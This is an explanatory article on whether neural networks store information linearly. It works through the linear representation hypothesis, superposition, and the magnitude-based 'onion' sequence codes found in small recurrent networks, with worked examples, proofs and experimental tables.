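# When neural networks store information nonlinearly, and whether large transformers do

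## What it means to store information linearly or nonlinearly

A neural network processes its input as lists of numbers. The list at a given point in the computation is called an activation vector. In a language model, these vectors hold what the model has computed so far about the text, such as which word came last, whether the sentence is a question, and what language it is in. Interpretability researchers try to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, so they need to know the format in which activation vectors store information. Most of their tools assume a simple format, in which each property of the input has its own direction and the activation vector is a sum of these directions.

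Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found small networks that depart from this format. They trained recurrent networks to repeat a short sequence of random tokens (the units, such as words or letters, that a language network takes in). The smallest networks stored each token along the same directions whatever its position in the sequence, and marked the position by the size of the stored vector. No linear tool can read the whole sequence from such a vector. These networks had only 48 or 64 numbers in their activation vectors, while a large language model has thousands. Csordás and colleagues thought large models might face similar pressure, because they must fit an enormous number of properties into a comparatively small vector, but did not test this. Whether large language models store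 anything in this way depends partly on the evidence and partly on what "linear" means, since researchers use the word for several different things.

### Vectors, features and two kinds of network

An activation vector with d entries is an arrow in d-dimensional space, with a direction and a magnitude. The magnitude, also called the length or norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, write the vector as h = ‖h‖ · ĥ, where ‖h‖ is the length and ĥ is an arrow of length one in the same direction. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the second token is b" or "the text is about dogs". It has a value for every input, which is 1 or 0 for a yes-or-no property and can be other numbers for a matter of degree.

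A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and carries a single activation vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which Csordás and colleagues used, the new state is a blend of the old state and a candidate vector:

h_t = (1 − g_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + g_t ⊙ u_t

Here the network computes the candidate u_t from the new token and the old state, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Each entry of the gate g_t is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the matching entry in the old state the candidate replaces. The state keeps the same width N however long the input gets, so a network that must repeat a sequence after reading its last token has to do so from these N numbers alone.

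A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, keeps an activation vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each block reads this vector x and adds its result z, so that x becomes x + z. Attention blocks bring in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, while multilayer perceptrons, the other main kind of block, work on one token's vector at a time. In a set of Stanford slides, Işık (2026) gives an example of a perceptron step: the block checks the vector for a "Michael" direction and a "Jordan" direction and, if both are there, adds a "plays basketball" direction. Each check is a dot product, which multiplies the activation vector by a fixed vector entry by entry and adds up the results.

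### The linear representation hypothesis, strong and weak

The idea that networks work this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave it its current form, in which each feature has a fixed direction and the activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. The paper argued for it partly from observation and partly from efficiency. Most of a network's computation consists of linear functions, which multiply by fixed weights and add. If a feature has a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out in one step, whereas decoding a feature stored nonlinearly would take several layers.

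Vectors with d entries can point in at most d directions that are all at right angles to one another, and language models appear to need far more features than that. Superposition is a proposed explanation of how they store the extra features. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. This causes interference, which is the error in reading one feature that comes from other active features. Interference stays low as long as few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a toy network that had to store five features in two numbers. The network kept only the two most important features when all of them were active all the time, but began to store the others too when features were rarely active. Superposition is still a linear representation because the vector remains a sum of fixed directions,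 even though those directions are not all at right angles.

Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some or many of the features that networks use have linear directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority do. Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thought the weak form well supported but the strong form speculative, because finding linear features, however many, is little evidence about what else a network represents. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title than "could be wrong". Csordás and colleagues add that the field has converged on methods that can only find what fits the hypothesis. One proposal for making models safe is to list all of a model's features and check each one, but as Smith points out, this plan may be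 unsound if some of what the model represents has no direction to list.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted five papers that used the term up to 2022 and 612 by December 2025. They observe that a single counterexample would refute the strong form of the hypothesis, while almost nothing could refute the weak form. Csordás and colleagues have already found a counterexample in small recurrent networks, which refutes the strong form as a claim about every neural network. Their result settles little about large transformers, where the useful question is how often a model stores information nonlinearly, and what kind of information it stores that way.

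Researchers mainly use probes and interventions to find out how a network stores information. A probe is a small model trained to read a feature from activation vectors. A linear probe uses one dot product for each feature, sometimes with a cutoff, while a nonlinear probe may be a small neural network. A successful probe shows that the information is in the vector, but the network may never use it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing the activation vector, running the rest of the network, and checking whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts.

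A linear probe that fails is harder to interpret than one that succeeds, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues describe a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, which looked like evidence that the transformer stored this information nonlinearly. When researchers trained the same kind of probe to tell "my" pieces from "your" pieces, accuracy reached 99 per cent.

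### Writing linearly and reading linearly

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish two meanings of "features are linear". Let f be the activation vector for some text, with d entries, and let z be the list of all m feature values for that text.

- Linear representation: f = Az. Here A is a fixed table of numbers with d rows and m columns. Column i is the direction of feature i, so this is the weighted sum of Elhage and colleagues.
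- Linear accessibility: z ≈ Bᵀf. Here B is another fixed table of the same shape. Column i is the probe vector of feature i, and its dot product with f must come within a small error ε of the feature's true value.

Linear representation concerns how a network writes information into a vector, while linear accessibility concerns how a later layer or a probe can read it out. Elhage and colleagues treated the two as occurring together. They do when all the feature directions are at right angles, and they can even when directions overlap. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" the direction (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. A text with a cat value of 2 and a happy value of 3 gives the vector (5, 3). The probe vector (1, −1) returns the exact cat value, 2, and the probe vector (0, 1) returns the exact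 happy value, 3. These readings are accurate because each probe vector is at right angles to the other feature's direction.

The condition fails when two features share a direction. Suppose a network has to store one of the four possible two-letter sequences of a and b, with a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). It adds the first letter's vector to 0.4 times the second letter's vector, the same factor that Csordás and colleagues use in a toy model.

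| Sequence | Activation vector | Length of the vector |
|---|---|---|
| aa | (1.4, 0) | 1.40 |
| ab | (1, 0.4) | 1.08 |
| ba | (0.4, 1) | 1.08 |
| bb | (0, 1.4) | 1.40 |

If the features are "the first letter is a", "the first letter is b", "the second letter is a" and "the second letter is b", their directions are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4). Every vector in the table is the sum of the directions of its active features, so f = Az holds exactly. Each sequence also has its own vector, so no information is missing.

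Yet no linear probe can read the second letter. The four vectors lie on one straight line, in the order aa, ab, ba, bb, and the dot product with any fixed vector rises steadily, falls steadily or stays the same along that line. The first letter runs a, a, b, b, so a cutoff in the middle separates the two cases. The second letter runs a, b, a, b, so no single cutoff works. A probe that should return 1 when the second letter is "a" and 0 otherwise has a worst-case error of at least 0.5, which it achieves only by returning 0.5 for all four sequences. This happens because both letters are stored along the same direction, so any probe's response to an "a" in second place is 0.4 times its response to an "a" in first place.

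A nonlinear reader can recover both letters. In the vector (0.4, 1) the second entry is larger, so the first letter is b. Subtracting b leaves (0.4, 0), which is a small a, so the second letter is a. In this method, called peeling, the reader identifies the largest item, subtracts it, and then identifies the next. Peeling is nonlinear because what the reader subtracts depends on what it has just found.

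A note by Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) offers a sharper test of whether the code in the table is linear. In a linear representation, features combine by addition, and scaling a feature's vector changes only how strongly the feature is present. The code in the table passes on addition. If the feature is "a", the code fails on scaling, because shrinking the vector to 0.4 of full size changes the letter's place, not its strength. If the features are "a in first place" and "a in second place", addition still works, but the two features share one direction. Olah considered also requiring that a linear function can roughly recover a feature's strength, and the second letter fails that too. Elhage and colleagues had already conceded that linearity depends on what one counts as a feature, and that some nonlinear codes look linear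 if one allows exotic enough features. That is fair, but relabelling the features does not let a linear probe recover the second letter.

### Circles, total length and relative size

Researchers call at least three kinds of storage "nonlinear", and linear tools work better on some of them than on others.

Curved features cause the least difficulty for linear methods. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, so the feature is not linear in the sense of lying along a single direction, but two dot products are enough to give a point's position in the circle's plane. For seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, the dot product with Monday's direction is 1 for Monday and at most about 0.62 for any other day, so a single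 linear probe with a cutoff can pick out Monday. Engels and colleagues call such features linear in the sense that they occupy a low-dimensional linear subspace. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, have since argued that the days of the week are seven separate states rather than a continuous ring. This changes the account of what lies between the days, but the days still lie in the same subspace.

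A total-norm code stores information in the length of the whole activation vector. Vardhan and Teja note that the linear representation hypothesis, as usually stated, doesn't cover magnitude, so such a code would fall outside it. The code would also be easy to detect and destroy, because dividing every vector by its length erases it. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested for this in seven language models by training linear probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on the full activation vectors, on the same vectors divided by their length, and on the length alone. The probes on rescaled vectors closely matched those on full vectors, while the probes on length alone stayed near chance. A total-norm code therefore looks unlikely, at least for these concepts.

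In an onion representation, as Csordás and colleagues named what they found, each item keeps its direction, and its size relative to the other items marks its position. The code in the table is a small example. A sum of features doesn't otherwise record order, because a + b and b + a are the same vector. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) raises this kind of problem more generally, asking whether networks have structure beyond a "bag of features". A network can mark order by giving each position its own set of directions, which stays linear but takes more space, or by using size, as an onion representation does.

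The length of the whole vector barely helps in reading such a code. In the table, ab and ba have the same length, and so do aa and bb, so length shows only whether the two letters match. Dividing by length preserves the code. It turns (1, 0.4) into (0.93, 0.37) and (0.4, 1) into (0.37, 0.93), and the larger entry still gives the first letter. The test of Aparin and Gaintseva therefore cannot rule out onion representations. If they had looked for the second letter in the table, their length-only probe would have stayed at chance, and their linear probes would have failed equally on full and rescaled vectors.

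## How a small recurrent network stores a sequence at different scales

The two-letter code in the table above stores its second letter at 0.4 of full size. Csordás and colleagues found that small gated recurrent units store sequences of up to nine tokens in a similar way, writing each new token at a smaller scale than the last. In their repeat task, the network reads one to nine tokens, each one of 30 symbols, followed by an end-of-input token, and must then output the same tokens in the same order. During the output, each token the network produces becomes its next input (autoregressive feedback). The researchers trained the networks on a million sequences and tested them on 5,000 others. Networks with 48 entries in the hidden state repeated 95 per cent of the test sequences without a mistake, and those with 64 entries repeated 97 per cent.

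The researchers first tested whether the network stored each position in its own set of directions. They learned a rotation of the hidden state, assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position, and copied a position's dimensions from one sequence's state into another's. If each position had its own directions, the network would then output the copied token at that position. This never worked when the hidden state had 48 or 64 entries. Assigning directions to pairs of neighbouring tokens raised the success rate only to 1 per cent. The researchers then formed a different hypothesis by looking at the update gates.

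### How closing gates make each token smaller

In the 64-entry network the gates g_t, which control how much of the old state each step replaces, start open and close gradually, all at about the same pace. (In much wider networks the gates shut abruptly, different entries at different positions, which gives each position its own entries.)

Suppose, to keep things simple, that every entry has the same gate value and that the candidate vector u_t depends only on the token at step t. The network writes this token at size g_t, and each later step keeps only part of it. After L tokens its size is

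g_t × (1 − g_{t+1}) × (1 − g_{t+2}) × … × (1 − g_L)

If the gate stayed at 0.5, three tokens would end up with sizes 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, from oldest to newest. The oldest token ends up largest only if the gate closes fast enough. For example, gate values of 1, 0.286 and 0.103 give sizes of 0.641, 0.256 and 0.103, each about 0.4 times the one before.

### A toy model worked by hand

Csordás and colleagues built a toy model that isolates this mechanism. Its memory consists of a vector h and a number s, the current scale, which starts at 1. For each input token with vector x, the model adds s·x to h and then multiplies s by 0.4. When the input ends, the model resets s to −1, so the same rule now subtracts tokens from h. Training adjusts only the token vectors and the output layer. All five trained copies reached perfect accuracy.

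Take three tokens at right angles to one another, a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and c = (0, 0, 1). The model stores the sequence (a, b, c) as

a + 0.4b + 0.16c = (1, 0.4, 0.16)

To repeat the sequence, the output layer picks the token with the largest entry. That token becomes the next input, and the model subtracts it at the current scale.

| Step | Memory | Output | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
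| 1 | (1, 0.4, 0.16) | a | 1 × a |
| 2 | (0, 0.4, 0.16) | b | 0.4 × b |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0.16) | c | 0.16 × c |

Repeated tokens share an entry. The model stores (b, a, a) as b + 0.4a + 0.16a, which is (0.56, 1, 0). It outputs b and subtracts it, leaving (0.56, 0, 0). It then outputs a and subtracts 0.4a, leaving (0.16, 0, 0), so it outputs a again. This works only because the model keeps track of the scale. If it cleared the whole entry after the first a, it would lose the last token.

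Peeling works with a factor of 0.4 because the oldest remaining token always outweighs everything after it. The hardest case is a sequence such as (a, b, b, b, …), where all the later tokens are the same. For a factor γ, the entry for a is 1 and the entry for b is γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which approaches γ/(1 − γ) as the sequence gets longer. This limit is below 1 only if γ is below 0.5. At 0.4, the later tokens add up to at most 0.67, so the first token always leads by at least a third of its size. At 0.6, the sequence (a, b, b, b) has an entry of 1 for a and 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 = 1.176 for b, so the model would wrongly output b first. Some factors above 0.5 also lose information. At about 0.618, γ + γ² equals 1, so (a, b, b) and (b, a, a) produce the same vector and no method could tell them apart.

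### Why no linear readout finds the second token

A linear readout with a cutoff can identify the first token in the toy model. The entry for a is at least 1 if a comes first and at most 0.67 if it doesn't, so a cutoff of 0.8 separates the two cases. No such readout exists for the second token. The earlier table showed this for two letters in two dimensions, and it holds much more generally.

Suppose some fixed vector w could detect "position 2 holds b", meaning that its dot product with the memory is above a cutoff exactly when the second token is b. Write w_a for the dot product of w with a, and likewise w_b and w_x, where x is any third token. Now compare three sequences:

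- (a, b, x) scores w_a + 0.4w_b + 0.16w_x, which must be above the cutoff.
- (b, a, x) scores w_b + 0.4w_a + 0.16w_x, which must not be.
- (a, a, x) scores w_a + 0.4w_a + 0.16w_x, which must not be.

The score of (a, b, x) must therefore be higher than that of (b, a, x). The difference is 0.6(w_a − w_b), so w_a must be greater than w_b. The score of (a, b, x) must also be higher than that of (a, a, x). That difference is 0.4(w_b − w_a), so w_b must be greater than w_a. These requirements contradict each other, so no such w exists.

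The proof does not depend on the number of dimensions or the angles between the tokens, so a wider vector would not help as long as each token keeps the same direction at every position. The proof works for any factor between 0 and 1, and the same comparison between the first position and any later one rules out a linear readout for that later position too. A single neuron in a following layer would not help either. Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and an increasing activation function to a linear probe does not let it separate any more cases, because such a function leaves the scores in the same order.

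As with the two-letter code, the stored vector is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, now with 270 possible features (30 tokens in each of nine positions). An onion representation therefore meets the definition of linear representation but fails linear accessibility. Csordás and colleagues make a similar observation about their trained networks. They define a function that turns the hidden state into a list of tokens plus a small remainder, and its inverse is a weighted sum, so only decoding needs a nonlinear method. They still call the code nonlinear because no position has its own linear subspace.

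### Editing and reading the trained networks

To test whether the trained networks used such a code, Csordás and colleagues tried to change one token in the hidden state and leave the rest alone. To replace the token at position j, they added a scaled difference between two token vectors:

s = gγʲ + βj + b

h′ = h + s ⊙ (x̂ − x)

The vectors x and x̂ represent the old and new tokens. The researchers learned them from scratch, along with g, γ, β and b, each a list with one number per entry of the hidden state (this g is not the gate). The main part of the formula is gγʲ, which shrinks exponentially with position. With g = 2.5, γ = 0.4 and both β and b at zero, it gives the toy model's scales of 1, 0.4 and 0.16. Replacing token b with token c in the second place of (a, b, c) then means adding 0.4(c − b) to (1, 0.4, 0.16), which gives (1, 0, 0.56), the code for (a, c, c).

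After this edit, the networks with 48 entries output the intended sequence 83 per cent of the time, and those with 64 entries 87 per cent. When the researchers fixed γ and β at 1, so that the scale rose steadily with position instead of decaying, accuracy fell to 21 per cent, which shows that the decay matters. But the edit also works on much wider networks that store each position in its own subspace, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion representation. The evidence for one is that the edit works in networks where copying subspaces fails.

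The toy model scales a whole token by one number, but the fitted formula scales each entry separately, so a token's direction can change from one position to the next. Suppose a token has the vector (1, 1), and each new position multiplies its first entry by 0.4 and its second by 0.6. In second place the token is (0.4, 0.6), which points 11 degrees away from (1, 1). A linear probe with the vector (−5, 5) can then tell the two places apart, returning 0 for the first and 1 for the second. This readout is fragile, because errors of 0.1 in each entry can shift the result by 1. The probe also returns 1 for the token in third place, (0.16, 0.36), and telling all three places apart would take a third entry with a different decay rate. The proof therefore covers only a pure onion representation, in which each token is scaled by a single number, and how well a linear probe works on a trained network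 has to be measured.

Csordás and colleagues measured it by training several probes on the final hidden states of the 64-entry networks. A linear probe that had to predict the whole sequence at once was right about 1 per cent of the time, and a probe with a hidden layer about 4 per cent. They also designed a probe that peels. It starts from the hidden state, r₀, and repeats two steps for each position j:

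y_j = the token that a classifier picks from r_{j−1}

r_j = r_{j−1} − s_j ⊙ E[y_j]

E[y_j] is a learned vector for the chosen token, and s_j has the same form as the scale in the editing formula. The classifier is a small neural network with layer normalization, which the researchers added because it made training much faster. This probe was 97 per cent accurate, and 92 per cent accurate for the networks with 48 entries. So the hidden state held all the tokens, and a method that subtracts what it has read could recover them where a linear probe could not.

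Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) found that the drift in direction was large in a different network, which they describe in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*. They studied an LSTM, an older gated design that carries two vectors from step to step, trained to repeat English words sound by sound. They measured each sound's contribution as the change in the state when the network reads it. The contributions got smaller along the word, as in an onion representation. But the same sound pointed in nearly the same direction only at nearby positions, and at distant positions its directions were nearly perpendicular. Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a "spiral", in which each position shrinks a sound's contribution and turns it by a fixed angle.

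Momeni and colleagues compared the two accounts by editing one sound and checking whether the network produced the intended word. When the edit changed a real word into a made-up one, the spiral formula succeeded 72 per cent of the time and the onion formula 63 per cent. When it changed a made-up word into a real one, the figures were 93 and 90 per cent. The turning accounts for the gain, since adding it to a scale that only decays raised accuracy from 64 to 72 per cent. Adding it to the onion formula lowered accuracy from 65 to 62 per cent, probably because the βj term already lets the direction drift. The result shows that a network can use size and direction together to mark position, but it comes from a single trained network and does not show that the GRUs of Csordás and colleagues also turn their tokens. Where directions drift this far, a linear probe is more likely to tell early positions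 from late ones, though neighbouring positions remain hard to separate.

### Reading in order

In an onion representation, changing the fifth token takes a single addition if the token already there is known, but reading that token requires first reading and subtracting the four before it. Csordás and colleagues say that the scheme therefore suits memorizing a sequence in order or in reverse, but cannot serve as general storage from which a network can fetch any item at any time. They add that it is unclear whether the scheme would be useful to models trained on more complex tasks.

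With peeling, one wrong output can also cause later ones. Suppose the toy model holds (a, b, c) and the first output is mistakenly b. Subtracting b at full scale changes the coefficients of a, b and c from (1, 0.4, 0.16) to (1, −0.6, 0.16). The next output is a, and subtracting 0.4a leaves (0.6, −0.6, 0.16), so the third output is also a. After one mistake, the model has output (b, a, a) instead of (a, b, c), with every position wrong. If each position had its own directions, a mistake at one position would not spread to the others this way.

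Psychologists call the pattern of stronger early items a primacy gradient, and models of human working memory have long used a similar method to read it. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* describes a kind of model in which the most active item comes out first and then suppresses its own activity, so the next item can follow.

### How much room rounding leaves

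Each new token is stored at a smaller scale than the last, so rounding eventually erases new tokens. Neural networks often use the 16-bit format bfloat16, which has 8 bits of precision, compared with 24 for ordinary 32-bit numbers (*BF16 Component-Product Emulation of FP32 and FP64 GEMM on Intel AMX*, 2026). In bfloat16, the gap between 1 and the next larger number is about 0.0078 (*Reduced-Precision Stochastic Simulation for Mathematical Biology*, 2026), so rounding can change a value just above 1 by up to half of that, or 0.0039. The seventh token in the toy model has a scale of 0.4⁶, or 0.0041, which is barely larger than this rounding error.

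For example, suppose *a* is the first and seventh token of a sequence and appears nowhere else. Its entry should be 1.0041. The closest available numbers are 1 and 1.0078, and 1.0078 is slightly closer, so after the model subtracts the first *a*, it is left with 0.0078 for the second, nearly twice the correct 0.0041. If *a* is instead the first and eighth token, the entry should be 1.0016, which rounds to 1, so the second *a* is lost. With 32-bit numbers, this loss would not occur until the twentieth token.

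In the toy model, a token that occurs only once is less likely to lose precision, because the number format stores small and large numbers with the same relative precision. A small value loses precision when it shares an entry with a large one. In a trained network this is likely to happen even without repeated tokens, since the vectors of different tokens can use the same entries.

A factor closer to 0.5 would keep the late tokens larger. At 0.49, the ninth token has a scale of 0.0033, about five times its scale at 0.4. But the later tokens could then together reach 96 per cent of the first token's size, which would leave a margin of 4 per cent for other errors, compared with 33 per cent at 0.4.

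Csordás and colleagues nevertheless found that their networks learned onion representations easily in bfloat16. As a possible explanation, they suggest that many entries of the hidden state carry the same information and work together as an ensemble. This could help if the entries round differently. Averaging 16 entries with independent rounding errors would reduce the typical error to a quarter, which is enough for one or two more tokens at a factor of 0.4. Exact copies would all round the same way, so averaging them would not reduce the error. The researchers say that the capacity of such representations remains unclear.

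## Which recurrent networks do this: width, feedback and training data

Besides the networks with 48 and 64 entries in the hidden state, Csordás and colleagues trained networks with 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 entries on the same repeat task, five times at each width. The widest stored each position in its own set of directions, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts. The researchers attributed the difference to narrow networks having too few dimensions to keep all the positions apart. But they trained a second set of networks without autoregressive feedback, and these used separate directions at widths where the first set did not.

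### From shared directions to separate ones

The researchers compared the widths by editing the final hidden state in three ways and counting how often the network then output exactly the intended sequence.

The single-token edit assumes that each position has its own directions in the hidden state. For an intended output of (b, d, a, c), the researchers run the network on one sequence with the wrong tokens in first and third place, such as (e, d, f, c), and on another with the right tokens in those places and wrong ones in the others, such as (b, g, a, h). They copy the directions for the first and third positions from the second hidden state into the first. Each position has an even chance of being replaced, so this edit typically changes about half the tokens at once.

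The token-pair edit assumes that the network stores neighbouring tokens together, here as (b, d), (d, a) and (a, c). It changes one token at a time by copying the directions of every pair that contains it. The sequence that supplies the new token must have the same neighbours on either side. The onion edit also changes one token, by adding the scaled difference between two token vectors. The table gives the average over five runs, in per cent.

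| Width N | Repeat task | Single-token edit | Token-pair edit | Onion edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 100 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 100 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 100 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The change is gradual. Networks with 512 or more entries clearly keep the positions apart, and those with 64 or fewer clearly do not. In between, the token-pair edit succeeds at much smaller widths than the single-token edit. Csordás and colleagues suggest that feedback makes pairs useful, because a network that receives its last output, d, as input can find the stored pair that begins with d and output its second token. Pairs alone would not be enough, because the networks correctly repeat sequences such as (a, b, a, c), in which two pairs begin with a.

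The middle rows could also mean that each token has its own directions but neighbouring positions overlap. The token-pair edit would still succeed in that case, because the two hidden states encode the same neighbours and copying the overlap does no harm. Linear probe results support this reading. Across the six widths, the probe's accuracy on whole sequences was 1, 1, 31, 89, 97 and 99 per cent. The 89 per cent was at N = 256, where the single-token edit worked only 18 per cent of the time. The edit is the stricter test, because it requires that no dimension serve two positions, while a probe only needs some readout for each position.

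The onion edit works at every width, even where the network clearly uses separate directions. Csordás and colleagues think this is because all the networks start with open gates and close them in order as the sequence goes on, and because the editing formula has its own scale for each entry of the hidden state. For example, suppose a network stores three tokens in three separate groups of entries. The scale on the middle group must be 1 for an edit to the second token and 0 for an edit to the first or third. The formula gγʲ + βj + b gives these values at positions j = 1, 2 and 3 when g = −16, γ = 0.5, β = −3 and b = 11. With nine positions, the formula cannot produce a single isolated peak in the middle, but the researchers suggest that many entries with different decay rates can together come close enough.

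The peeling probe is no more selective, since it read essentially every sequence from the networks with 128 or more entries. The networks with 48 and 64 entries are distinctive because every linear method fails on them.

### Is the cause a shortage of space?

Csordás and colleagues explain the results by counting directions. A network that uses a separate direction for each token in each position needs about 300 directions by their count (270 exactly), but the smaller networks have only 48 or 64 dimensions. An onion representation needs only 30 directions because it reuses them at each scale.

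This explanation fits the table, but the count does not set a minimum width. Thirty tokens could be spaced evenly around a circle in two dimensions, 12 degrees apart, and an output layer that picks the highest dot product would identify each one. An error would have to reach about a tenth of the vector's length before a token was read as its neighbour. Nine such circles, one for each position, need only 18 dimensions. Experiments would have to show whether a real network can learn such an arrangement and read it reliably.

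As a control, the researchers trained the same networks again, changing only the input during the output phase. At every step of that phase, the network received an uninformative filler token instead of its own last output. The next table compares the two sets of networks, again in per cent.

| Width N | Linear probe, with feedback | Linear probe, without | Single-token edit, with feedback | Single-token edit, without | Onion edit, with feedback | Onion edit, without |
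|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 31 | 0 | 6 | 83 | 24 |
| 64 | 1 | 89 | 0 | 37 | 87 | 41 |
| 128 | 31 | 98 | 1 | 100 | 89 | 76 |
| 256 | 89 | 100 | 18 | 100 | 91 | 92 |

At N = 64, the network without feedback repeated essentially all the test sequences, and the network with feedback repeated 97 per cent. A linear probe could read 89 per cent of the sequences from the network without feedback, but only 1 per cent from the one with it. So 64 entries are enough for a mostly linear code that solves the task. At N = 128, the single-token edit always worked without feedback and almost never worked with it. The networks with feedback did not use separate directions, although this width had room for them.

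The token-pair edit worked 95 per cent of the time at N = 64 without feedback. Csordás and colleagues conclude that these networks store pairs. But overlap between neighbouring positions seems a more likely explanation for this result, because a network that never receives its last output has no obvious use for looking up pairs.

Without feedback, networks with N = 48 did not solve the task well, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of fitting 300 directions into 48 dimensions. Yet these networks did not use an onion representation instead. The onion edit succeeded only 24 per cent of the time.

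### Why the decoder matters

In another test, Csordás and colleagues trained new recurrent decoders to read the hidden states of the networks already trained with feedback. At N = 64, a decoder that received its own outputs recovered 98 per cent of the sequences, and one without this feedback recovered 25 per cent. At N = 48, the figures were 97 and 10 per cent. They conclude that a decoder needs feedback to read an onion representation.

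That claim is slightly too strong, partly because of the 25 per cent and partly because the paper's own peeling probe works from the hidden state alone. An onion representation needs a decoder that can identify a token and then subtract it, and output feedback is an easy way to provide one. A gated recurrent unit that receives its last output only has to subtract it, whereas a unit without feedback would have to work out which token is largest and remove it in a single update.

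A narrow network does not learn an onion representation unless its decoder can peel. Such a decoder is not enough by itself, since the networks with 1,024 entries also had feedback and used separate directions. The experiments do not explain why training settles on an onion representation at N = 64, where a linear code would also work. An onion representation may be easier to learn because all the gates can close together, instead of each group of entries closing at its own time, but Csordás and colleagues did not test this.

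For one class of network, the need for a suitable decoder follows from simple algebra. Suppose that each output step multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix A, with no feedback and no other change, and that the output layer W turns the state into a score for each token. If h is the state when the input ends, the scores after k steps are

WAᵏh

For any given k, WAᵏ is a fixed matrix, so the network's output at each step is a linear readout of h, and the proof in the previous section rules out a pure onion representation. The proof was about a single cutoff, but it also covers a readout that picks the highest score, because comparing two scores is the same as applying a cutoff to their difference.

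Dräger (2026), in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, trained linear networks of this type and nonlinear recurrent networks, all with 128 entries, to copy sequences without feedback. Each network read eight symbols, drawn from a set of 16, and an instruction to repeat them two, three or four times and then stop. All ten networks learned the task almost perfectly. Peeling would suit this task badly even with feedback, because it erases the sequence on the first pass, when the network still has more copies to produce.

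Dräger was mainly interested in how the networks stop at the right point. After subtracting the average state for each symbol, Dräger could largely read the number of remaining outputs from two linear directions in the nonlinear networks. Dräger also learned an edit that moves the state to where it would be with one fewer copy left to produce. After this edit, 94 per cent of new sequences came out complete and exactly one copy shorter. Dräger did not test how the nonlinear networks store the symbols themselves, so the study rules out a pure onion representation only in the linear networks.

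### Temporal superposition

A network that is short of space and cannot peel can still let the directions for different positions overlap. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) studied this case, which they call temporal superposition, in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs under Memory Demands*. Ordinary superposition packs many features into fewer dimensions. In a recurrent network, the same feature also needs a different direction depending on how long ago it occurred, because the network has to treat an input from one step ago differently from one three steps ago. The directions can therefore outnumber the dimensions even with only one feature.

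The networks read a stream of numbers, most of them zero in the sparse case, and had to output each number after a fixed delay of k steps. The hidden state usually had two entries so the researchers could draw it. In a linear network, each input enters the hidden state along one direction, and every later step multiplies it by the same matrix, which can rotate and shrink it.

Take a delay of one step, and suppose that each step turns the state by 90 degrees and shrinks it to 0.8 of its size. An input of 1 then moves through the plane like this:

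| Steps since the input | Position in the hidden state | Readout with (0, 1.25) | After setting negative values to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (0, 0.8) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (−0.64, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, −0.51) | −0.64 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.41, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, 0.33) | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The input lines up with the readout vector exactly when it is due. It then spirals towards zero, but lines up with the readout vector again on the way, which causes interference. Sharma and colleagues found that trained linear networks learn spirals of this general kind, and that with two entries a shrinking spiral works best for this task.

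The last column shows the effect of adding a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Anything that points away from the readout then produces no output, so half the plane can store inputs without affecting the output. When nonzero inputs were rare, networks with a ReLU on the output learned to rotate waiting inputs through this half, and an input rotated roughly 270 degrees before it was due. When inputs were frequent, it rotated only about 90 degrees. The researchers' explanation is that frequent inputs often overlap in time, and a waiting input with a large negative readout could then cancel the one that is due.

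Networks that also had a ReLU in the recurrence could do better than a spiral. They held the inputs they had yet to use in the free half of the plane and deleted each one soon after using it, whereas a linear network can only let old inputs fade.

These networks mark an input's age by how far they have rotated it, so the representation is linear, with overlapping directions. They could hardly have marked age by size, because the inputs were numbers of varying size that the network had to reproduce. An input of 0.4 at full scale looks the same as an input of 1 scaled by 0.4, so size could not have shown both value and age. In the repeat task, each token is either present or absent, so size is free to mark position.

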